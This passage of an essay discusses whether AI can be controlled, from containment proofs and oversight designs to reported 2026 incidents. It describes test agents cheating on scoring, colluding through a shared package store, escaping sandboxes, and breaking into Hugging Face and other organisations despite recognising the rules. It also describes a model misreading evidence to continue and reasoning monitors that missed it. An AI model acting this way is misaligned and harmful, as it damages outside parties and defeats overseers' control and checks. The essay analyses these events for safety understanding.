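To apply this to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program, that its input could be as complex as the state of the world, and that it could do at least one harmful thing. They call it containable if some strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy would need the perfect checker, so they conclude that nobody can contain a superintelligence.

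### What the proof leaves open

This proof applies equally to ordinary computers, if one ignores their memory limits, because nothing in it depends on intelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that people run billions of programs without any proof that they are safe, and that nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone will not start a nuclear war. People are still confident that it won't. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. Their doubt is reasonable because of what a superintelligence might be able to do, but the theorem gives no extra cause for worry.

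The proof also concerns a checker that works for every program. People can often settle particular cases even when no general method exists. One example, which Alfonseca and colleagues mention for another purpose, is the "busy beaver", the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops. No general method can identify busy beavers. When they wrote, the best known program with five internal states ran for 47,176,870 steps, and nobody had been able to show whether about 40 others of that size stopped. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all the remaining cases and confirmed the record with a computer-checked proof. But the difficulty grows quickly with the number of states. The best six-state program that Alfonseca and colleagues mention runs for more than 10<sup>36534</sup> steps.

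Engineers can write programs in ways that make them easier to check. They can also accept a checker that fails to clear some safe programs. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) explains that Turing's result does not rule out a checker that gives correct answers for some programs and no answer for others. Operators could then refuse to run anything the checker had not cleared. Compilers translate source code into a form a computer can run, and some already apply a similar rule. They reject any program that they cannot confirm uses memory safely, including many that would run without problems.

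A cautious checker of this kind would fail Alfonseca and colleagues' definition of containment, but only because it would sometimes stop a harmless action. Most of us would accept that for a machine that might kill people. However, the checker might also reject nearly everything useful.

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept the impossibility result and look for ways to work around it. They suggest starting with a small set of components that engineers have proved safe and combining them only in ways that preserve the safety proof. They would also force every system to stop after a fixed number of steps. If T in the proof above had to stop within a million steps, a checker could run it and see what happened.

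They also describe a filter, a second program that checks the AI's answer before it reaches anyone and replaces it with a harmless default if it fails. Only approved answers get out, whatever the AI does internally. For example, a medical AI might be free to suggest any treatment, but the filter would replace any answer recommending a dose above a fixed limit with "consult a doctor".

This moves the difficulty to building the judge. A dose limit is easy to write down, but nobody knows how to write a program that recognises every harmful plan. The guarantee may also fail when developers turn a model into an agent. A language model that writes one answer always stops if its developers set a maximum length. If they put it in a loop where each answer leads to another action, the loop may never end, and a series of approved steps may add up to something nobody would have approved. Melo and colleagues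 would also limit the loop, although this restricts what the agent can accomplish.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They accept that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but they think it could not work for machines that people want to use against epidemics, poverty and climate change. They may be right, but they do not prove this claim about how useful a restricted machine could be.

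### Wider arguments that control is impossible

In his book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024), Roman Yampolskiy argues that people cannot fully predict what a more intelligent system will do, understand its explanations or verify that it is safe. He adds that nobody has shown that the control problem can be solved, so the people building such systems should have to show that it can.

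He also thinks there is a trade-off between control and safety. Suppose a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop. A car that obeys literally might stop in the middle of a motorway. One that interprets the order more sensibly pulls over when it is safe, and one that interprets it more freely drives to the next rest stop because the passenger probably needs a toilet. A car that acts without waiting for orders takes her to the gym because exercise would be good for her. As the car makes more of the decisions, the passenger may be safer, but she has less control.

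This conflict is real, but it does not make control impossible. A passenger can let a car choose where to stop and still keep a brake pedal. Controlling a system also does not always require predicting it in detail. You cannot predict every move of the best chess program, or you could play as well as it does, but you can be sure that it will not affect anything outside the game, because it has no way to. Yampolskiy's argument is strongest for systems with broad access to the world, which have no such simple limit.

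Some writers draw a sweeping conclusion from several of these results. *The verification gap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that mathematical laws make absolute control impossible, and that effective safety checks must be as complex as the systems they oversee. *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable* argues that feedback could never keep track of all the effects that AI has on the world. But people rarely have absolute control over any technology. A thermostat can keep a house warm without detecting most of what happens in it. The harder problem is to identify the few things that people must never lose control of, and to find a way to measure them.

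Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues make another mathematical argument in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution to the AI alignment problem*, published in *PNAS Nexus* in April 2026. They say they have proved that misalignment is inevitable. They start from Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. They infer that a sufficiently general AI will face questions its rules cannot settle, and will then behave in ways nobody can fully predict. Any system built to supervise it would have the same limitation.

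Their supplementary material adds a version of the halting argument, about an AI agent that runs a program internally and settles on a constant answer only if that program stops. No general method can tell which agents of this kind will settle on an answer. They conclude that the same is true of any agent based on a language model, and that steering such an agent is also impossible.

Neither conclusion follows. A method may work for a particular agent even if no method works for all agents, and the example was designed to be unpredictable. Steering is also different from predicting. A shepherd can shut the gate without predicting where each sheep will run. Gödel's theorem has the same limitation here, because an unprovable statement about numbers may have no bearing on whether an AI cuts off a hospital's electricity.

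Their proposed remedy does not depend on the proof. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) describes it as an ecosystem of AI systems with different goals and values, in which the others resist any that becomes harmful. To test the idea, the researchers had language models debate ten subjects, including euthanasia and the exploitation of the Earth's resources, while provocateurs tried to change their opinions. Commercial models such as GPT-4 and Claude were hard to push into harmful positions. The researchers saw a drawback in this, because such a model would also be hard to correct if it were already wrong. Freely downloadable models changed their opinions more easily and expressed a wider range of views.

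The comparison was not entirely fair because the commercial models faced one human provocateur, while the downloadable ones faced two AI provocateurs. According to the 2025 preprint, this difference probably explains some of the extra variety. A debate is also a poor test of whether AI systems would restrain one another if they had money, computers or weapons to gain.

The researchers argue that the chance of every system turning harmful falls exponentially as the number of systems grows, provided the systems are independent. With ten systems and a 10% chance for each, the chance that all ten turn harmful is one in ten billion. But the chance that at least one does is 65%, so people would rely on the others to stop it. The systems are also unlikely to be independent, because developers train them on similar data with similar methods, and a flaw in one may well be in all of them.

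### Designs that might stay under control

If the difficulty comes from combining great ability with broad freedom to act, developers could avoid the combination. In an earlier essay, *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre recommends developing powerful tools for particular purposes instead of systems that are at once autonomous, general and more intelligent than people. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins can greatly help medical researchers without being able to negotiate, write software or plan a week ahead. Its mistakes can still be harmful, but it will not try to stop anyone from fixing them.

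Formal verification could strengthen the limits on more general systems. Engineers write down a property, such as "a person can always switch this program off", and prove that the program has it. In 2009 a team in Australia finished such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. The proof took about 20 person-years, although seL4 had fewer than 10,000 lines of code. Aguirre expects AI to make proofs possible for much larger programs, including "wrappers" that surround an AI and limit what it can do. AI systems have since become much better at writing computer-checked proofs, which makes this more plausible than it was a year ago.

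A proof covers only what engineers write down. Proving that the off switch works doesn't guarantee that a person will decide to press it. An AI proven to have no direct connection to the internet might still persuade an employee to connect it. The software wrapper around a model may be a few thousand lines long, but the model itself may consist of hundreds of billions of numbers that nobody can read like ordinary code.

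The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for work on neural networks, proposes building AI without goals of its own. In 2025 he and his colleagues described a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would develop theories from data, and another would use them to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. The system could help with research. It could also check each action an AI agent planned to take, estimate the chance of serious harm, and block the action if that chance was too high.

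A system that does not care what happens has no reason to resist shutdown, which would remove one of the main difficulties. But someone could put the goals back by repeatedly asking the system what to do next and feeding its answers to a program that carries them out, which would create an agent. Companies would also have to be willing to use the system even though customers are paying for agents. As a guard, it would have the same problem as Melo and colleagues' judge, because it has to recognise harm, but it would only have to estimate a probability, which is much easier than giving a perfect answer.

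### Using weaker systems to supervise stronger ones

Developers could also keep their agents and use other AI systems to help supervise them. An AI that people already trust could examine the work of a more capable one and point out the parts people should look at. This could help because a person who cannot check a long proof might still be able to judge an objection to one of its lines.

Some experiments support the idea that a weaker supervisor can oversee a more capable system. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had two AI models argue for different answers to questions about a story that the judge could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on answers from a much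 weaker model, including its mistakes. GPT-4 did considerably better than the weaker model, so a strong model can sometimes learn what a weak supervisor means despite the errors. But it did worse than it could have with correct answers.

In both experiments the researchers knew the right answers, so they could measure how well supervision worked. With a superintelligence, there might be nobody who knows the right answers. The results also depend on the size of the gap in ability. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues studied four games in which weaker models supervised stronger ones, and measured the gap with the rating system used in chess. At a gap of 400 rating points, where the stronger player can expect a score of about 91%, they estimated that supervision would succeed about 52% of the time in a debate and only 9% to 14% of the time in the other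 three games, even with the best choice of intermediate supervisors. Success rates were lower when the gap was larger.

*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reports that AI models increasingly cheat to get high scores in training, and that when developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. A supervisor that misses some of the cheating can therefore make the problem harder to see. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, considers present fixes promising but partial. The findings on cheating suggest that supervision has to improve as fast as the systems it supervises, though they do not show that it must fail.

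### Relying on alignment

People might not need to control an AI that reliably wanted what they wanted. Parents eventually give up control of their children, and most do not regret it. Alignment might also last even if control would fail, because an aligned system would have no reason to escape.

It is hard to know when to trust a system more capable than people, because a badly aligned one could behave well until people had given up the means to correct it. Aguirre points out that governments have put enormous effort into systems for controlling their most powerful weapons, rather than relying on good intentions. Some researchers therefore suggest training an AI to have only one aim, to remain open to correction by the people in charge, so that it would have no other goal that correction could interfere with. But developers would still have to instil that aim successfully, and the people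 in charge might misuse their power.

Less capable minds may also struggle to describe what they want from more capable ones. In *Ant aligned humans*, Conitzer imagines humans whose conduct has been shaped to suit ants. In one of his stories, the humans never develop science, and the ants might be happy with this because they don't know what science is. People who set a superintelligence's aims today might leave out something just as important, which is a reason to keep the ability to change those aims later.

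### Small risks repeated many times

Even a very reliable system may eventually fail if it acts often enough. Suppose each action has a chance *p* of causing a serious failure, and the failures are independent. The chance of getting through *n* actions without one is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If *p* is one in a million and *n* is a million, the result is about 63%. A company running 10,000 AI agents, each taking 100 actions an hour, would reach a million actions in one hour.

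Yampolskiy uses similar reasoning to argue that a superintelligence would need to be safe forever, which he compares to a perpetual motion machine. But a failure is a catastrophe only if people cannot correct it in time. If they catch and repair 99% of failures, the chance that any one action causes a lasting disaster falls from one in a million to one in a hundred million.

| Share of failures that people cannot correct | Chance of at least one such failure in a million actions |
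|---|---|
| 100% | 63% |
| 10% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% |

Correcting failures at a constant rate only delays disaster. If 1% of failures were beyond repair, the company's agents would again reach a 63% chance of disaster after 100 million actions, or just over four days. For the total risk to stay low, the risk in each period has to keep falling as people learn from each failure. If the chance of disaster were 1% in the first year and halved every year after that, the total would stay below 2% however long the system ran, so eventual disaster is not a mathematical certainty.

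The calculation also assumes that failures happen independently. If thousands of agents are copies of one model, a single flaw could affect all of them at once, and the AI that was supposed to catch the failure might have the same flaw. People could still recover if they kept the ability to override the agents and shut them down. A failure that destroyed that ability would be much worse, because people could not correct it or anything the agents did afterwards.

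## What tests and incidents show about control today

Nobody can test the arguments about superintelligence on a real superintelligent system. But AI companies do test what today's systems can do, and in 2026 they lost control of several of those tests. The Hugging Face incident was the most serious. It is also the best documented, because both companies involved and a team of outside investigators published accounts of it.

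### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a piece of software through one particular weakness, and the agents were told that they would fail if they used any other method. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it gives customers because they would have blocked the hacking it wanted to measure. It relied instead on sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments with no direct connection to the internet.

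Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of them. Each agent was meant to work alone, but on July 8 they began leaving messages for one another in a store of software packages that they all used. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved. Some agents also found a way through the store to the internet.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on this message board, about 700 of which went on to attack Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran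 on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

Between July 11 and 13, the agents broke into the systems that run Hugging Face's service. They ran their own code on 41 servers, copied four private code repositories and took passwords and keys that opened other systems.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first, with the help of an AI system that sorts through its security alerts. On July 16, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had attacked the company, but the company could not tell whose it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. On July 20, OpenAI discovered that the attackers were its own agents, after an alert about something else they were doing inside OpenAI's network. It told the public on July 21. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After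 Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

Safeguards also hindered the defenders. Commercial AI models refused to analyse the attack for Hugging Face because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company had to use a freely downloadable model.

The known damage was limited. Hugging Face found that the agents had got into some internal datasets and credentials, but saw no sign that they had tampered with anything its users download. It later narrowed the affected customer content to five datasets, all connected with hacking tests, according to the security company Rescana (2026). OpenAI (2026) disclosed in an update to its first statement that the agents also used four accounts at four other services. On July 19, agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI says its customers' data and its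 products were unaffected.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI had had several chances to stop the agents. They started using the package store as a message board in May, during training, and on May 26 an OpenAI team saw some of them reach the internet without permission. On June 27 a security tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff on call decided to let the test continue.

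On July 4 the agents used the store so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the weakness that had given agents control of it, installed a clean copy and resumed the tests on July 7. The next day, agents got back on the internet through a different weakness. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood what the messages meant.

OpenAI has since shut down the research model and removed the package store from its test environment. It is putting several independent barriers between its agents and the internet, and extending its monitoring of the reasoning that models write out as they work. Staff are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. OpenAI is also changing how it trains its models, and has written clearer rules about who can stop a test.

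OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It also reports that giving agents the instructions and software that customers' versions have can make them over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. These results are encouraging, but they come from OpenAI's own tests after the break-in, and Wijk and colleagues did not examine the new safeguards.

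### What the agents were after

OpenAI's first explanation was that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues think they did it mainly to learn how their work would be scored. The agents had already worked out how to generate the correct answers without solving the tasks, but they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and fail them for cheating.

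Hundreds of agents attacked a company to get past a check that they wrongly expected OpenAI to run on their work. They could have received full marks by handing in the answers.

Many of the agents recognised that they were breaking the rules. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another had a key that it could have used to delete or restart Hugging Face's servers. It decided not to because of the ethical risk, but continued the attack. Wijk and colleagues found one agent that refused to take part. They also found three to six that considered telling a human, but none that did.

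Some agents also gave up their own chance of passing to help the others. They ran risky experiments on their own test environments so that the group could learn from the results, and several crashed. This should worry researchers who, like Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues, hope that a variety of AI systems would restrain one another. But almost all of these agents ran on the same model, so the incident is not a fair test of a varied group.

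### How the agents influenced one another

The incident alone cannot show how much the agents influenced one another. More than 90% of the agents active on the message board at the height of the attack joined in, but agents with impossible tasks were the most likely to find the board, and they might have cheated anyway.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest and classify why they joined. It classified 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, so nearly all had a reason of their own to join. But it also classified 25 as taking on work that another agent had assigned or that the group had divided up, and 21 as wanting to help the others. The investigators did not have time to check these results closely.

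Wijk and colleagues believe the agents also reached several milestones together that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a long time. A company that tests its agents one at a time could therefore miss what they can do as a group.

If agents pick up cheating from one another, such a company could also underestimate how often they will cheat. Suppose one agent in fifty cheats when left alone. The company might expect about 20 cheats among 1,000 agents, but there could be many more if others copied the first few.

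### Other incidents in 2026

OpenAI's announcement led other developers to check their own records, and more cases came out over the next two months:

- On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic found the cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed.
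- On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* confirms this and adds that the testers had given the model internet access on purpose.
- On August 5 Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during a test, according to Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026). Meta did not name the model. SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026) identifies it on the strength of a report in The Information.
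- On August 7, Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that an OpenAI model had also compromised an outside organisation in a test run by Irregular, the company that had tested the Anthropic and Meta models.
- On September 9 Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It had by then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

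The evidence about Google is much weaker. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, lists an allegation that a coding agent running on Gemini 3.5 disrupted a working website in May. Google had not verified it.

In tests that Irregular ran, someone had left the internet connection open by mistake, so Anthropic's models could reach real systems without breaking out of anything. The models had been told there was no connection. Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company but attacked a real one with the same name. Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used what it obtained there to get into the company's database. A third model, built for internal research, broke into another company's systems but stopped when it identified them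 as real.

### Loss of control or poor security?

Some people see these events as the first small losses of control. Amodei fears that more capable agents with the same faults could soon do enormous damage. Others see them as failures of ordinary security by companies that trained models to get high scores and then gave them a way to cheat. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, stresses the design of the system, in which OpenAI let its agents use the package store, which turned out to lead to the internet.

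There is a strong case that better security could have prevented the incidents. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. OpenAI's agents found weaknesses that nobody knew about, which are harder to guard against, but its staff had weeks of warnings.

There is also good evidence that training contributed to this kind of behaviour. OpenAI reviewed its records and found that it had accidentally rewarded it. In one exercise, an agent was supposed to rebuild a software library without seeing the original, but it found a way to access the original, copied it and earned the reward. Such behaviour became more common as the research model's training went on. OpenAI also thinks the agents learned to cooperate from exercises in which it had given them an approved way to do so.

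The view that the models simply made an honest mistake is harder to defend. Anthropic took roughly that view in July, when it described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic accepted that the model believed this. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the model believed based on what it wrote.

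The company had changed its mind after running experiments. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original record and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but its behaviour hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Fresh copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the task's history were much more likely to say that the evidence came from a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

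Anthropic found that new monitors, which read a model's reasoning for signs of recklessness, would have missed this incident because the model's reasoning led them to the same false conclusion that it was in a simulation. This is a reason to be cautious about OpenAI's estimate of what its own monitoring would have caught.

Even so, none of this looks like an attempt to escape human control permanently. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the task, and no attempt to evade oversight. OpenAI's agents worked hard to deceive the automated scorer, but Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs of intent to deceive people. When Hugging Face locked them out, some agents treated the lockout as a service overload and waited for it to pass. People regained control within days, so these incidents were not the lasting loss of control that Carlsmith and others fear.

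But it is not very reassuring that the models were doing what training had taught them, because Carlsmith's argument requires only that developers train systems to seek power without meaning to. OpenAI did this without noticing. The agents were also a real example of instrumental convergence, since they collected passwords and gained control of servers because these might help them pass a test. Of the 100 agents whose reasoning the AI model sorted, 66 showed a general interest in getting hold of shared infrastructure or credentials.

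Thorstad's reply to that idea relied on AI systems having scruples. Some of these agents expressed scruples but mostly carried on anyway. However, their aims were narrow and short-term, and a system that breaks rules to pass a test is still far from one that would disempower humanity.

### What a contained incident can show

The summer's incidents show that today's agents will sometimes break rules they understand, and that a leading company can take more than a week to find out that its agents are attacking someone. They are also a small test of Carlsmith's hope that early failures will lead to corrections. OpenAI's repair in early July lasted about a day. Its response after July 20 was far more thorough, but it took a break-in at another company to prompt it.

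The attack ended partly by luck, so it doesn't show that people could stop a more capable group of agents. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some unexpected outside process shut them down, and Hugging Face had only the rest to deal with the next day. The agents had made no serious preparations to survive. Even so, on July 19, agents running on another OpenAI research model found keys left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access. Agents that meant to stay in control would presumably leave such keys behind on purpose.

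People can also study only the incidents they find. Anthropic's January case went unnoticed until August, and the company's first search missed it. A system good enough at hiding might never appear in the records, so a list of contained incidents is weak evidence of how many others there have been.

The investigation had limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove confidential details from their report, and they agreed not to examine whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and they acknowledge that it could have misled them. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* argued that this method would fail completely against a truly dangerous system.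 That seems right, but it matters less for these agents, which were very open about their plans in their written reasoning.

The incidents also don't show that something worse is coming. Newer models may behave better. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a safe simulation, and Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in about 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. But the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which this time was true. Researchers can't safely test a model by letting it attack a real company, and a model may behave better or worse against a real target than it does in a simulation.

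## How likely a catastrophe is, and the case that the danger is overstated

The incidents of 2026 are evidence of how AI agents behave, but they don't establish how likely a catastrophe is. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from well-known researchers that range from less than 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy), with Yoshua Bengio at 20% and Paul Christiano at 46%. They don't all define catastrophe the same way, but that can hardly explain such a wide gap.

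### What a probability means here

A probability of AI catastrophe measures how strongly a particular person expects one, rather like the odds at which they would bet on it. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting past fires in similar houses, but there have been no AI takeovers to count.

The psychologist David Mandel (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, calls this an extreme version of the reference class problem. To estimate a probability from past cases, you have to decide which cases are similar enough to count. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that any estimate should start from zero because humanity has never died out. But if humanity had died out, nobody would be left to observe it. Mandel points out that more than 99% of the species that have ever lived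 are extinct, which makes extinction look normal, at least over millions of years. Neither comparison includes a species that built something more intelligent than itself.

To estimate the risk, people rely on analogies or on step-by-step arguments like Carlsmith's. Hinton defended the 10% figure in a BBC interview, but he also said there that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. These statements conflict less than they seem to. As Axios explains, people inside an AI company may use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent.

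Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are worth very little. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) quotes her argument that predictions vary widely "because we are clueless". She still thinks the lower estimates are probably closer to the truth.

### What researchers and forecasters estimate

The most widely quoted figures come from surveys by AI Impacts. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), it surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 who had published in leading AI journals or conferences. One question was about the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kestin and Soares (2026) report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that the 1,321 people who answered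 it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because some researchers gave very high answers.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. The median had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%, according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). A quarter of the researchers put the chance at 1% or lower, and a quarter at 25% or higher, as shown by the figures in Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

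These answers are now two years old. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and more than four in ten put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century at 10% or more. The sample was small, and the poll came weeks after Coxon's resignation.

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, ran a tournament in 2022 that compared AI experts with "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events such as elections. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The superforecasters still considered AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction by then.

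The Forecasting Research Institute's newest figures, in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, date from May and June 2026, just before the Hugging Face incident. The institute asked experts how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's population within five years. This is a lower bar than extinction, because humanity could recover. The experts answered for two imagined futures, one in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant and one in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

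| Progress in AI up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Superforecasters think smaller AI disasters are likely. Their median estimate was a 70% chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The experts gave 62% and the public 35%.

Forecasters have often underestimated how fast AI would improve. Kestin and Soares note that AI reached a winning standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted. In 2025, experts surveyed for *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics. By September 2026,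 people were already using AI to answer complex mathematical problems that had gone unsolved for decades, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). This record is a reason to pay more attention to the table's second row than its first. It is weaker evidence that forecasters underestimate the danger, since they could be wrong about how fast AI will improve but right that people will cope with it.

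### How the question and the respondents change the answer

Survey results often change when people retell them. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described the latest median as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". But the survey question also covered permanent disempowerment, which people might survive. In *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* (2026), the security researcher Nathan Hamiel objects to grouping extinction with disempowerment. He thinks talk of imminent extinction is preposterous, but he gives disempowerment a probability above zero.

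Small changes in the wording of a survey question can greatly change the answers. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that in the 2023 survey, between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the wording. In the 2024 survey, researchers expected an even chance by 2042 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. For the automation of every occupation, the date was 2098. The two events sound almost identical, and the surveyors could not fully explain the 56-year gap.

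Portfolio describes a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open-ended question. This is compatible with the AI Impacts surveys, since a researcher may give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about fraud that is happening now.

Even professional forecasters make mistakes of this kind. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report after a critic spotted a problem with one question. The institute had asked people to predict how others would later judge the outcome, instead of asking how likely the outcome was.

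Survey results also depend on who responds. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses for its latest survey, got replies from about 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies publish less than they used to. However, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many optimists about what their field can achieve.

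Kestin and Soares offer an extreme example of selection. They surveyed 89 people who came to hear Soares talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The median answer was around 50% before the talk and around 70% afterwards. Respondents also had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Other surveys leave this open, and a reader of Hanania's article pointed out that some people who give low forecasts probably assume that governments will intervene. It would be a mistake to use those forecasts as a reason for governments not to intervene.

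A chatbot asked how likely an AI catastrophe is will probably repeat the survey results. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the same question. Their median answer was 10%, probably in part because their training data included the published polls.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society while people remained in charge. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they reject the picture of AI as a rival species that people will have to outwit. New technologies take time to adopt. Factories took decades to get much benefit from electric motors because their owners had to rearrange the buildings and the work. Hospitals and power companies have even more reason to go slowly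 with AI, since a mistake could kill someone and they would be liable for it.

This delay would give ordinary institutions time to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor also think familiar methods, such as restricting what a system can access, monitoring it and building in fail-safes, can keep AI under control even if its alignment is imperfect. On this view, a catastrophe would require many people and organisations to neglect precautions they already know how to take.

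Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, explain that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Later that year, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025) looked for points of agreement with people who expect much faster change. It predicts that AI will reach top scores on existing tests by 2028, but will still fail at some routine real-world tasks through at least 2029 and remain unsuitable where very high reliability is essential.

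The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control without alignment is enough. The group also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development within a few years.

Events in 2026 lend some support to each side. The Los Angeles Times reports that AI agents now negotiate with suppliers, compare insurance plans and answer email, but remain prone to errors. Kapoor's prediction about reliability covers another three years. Governments have also shown that they can act quickly. In June the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models.

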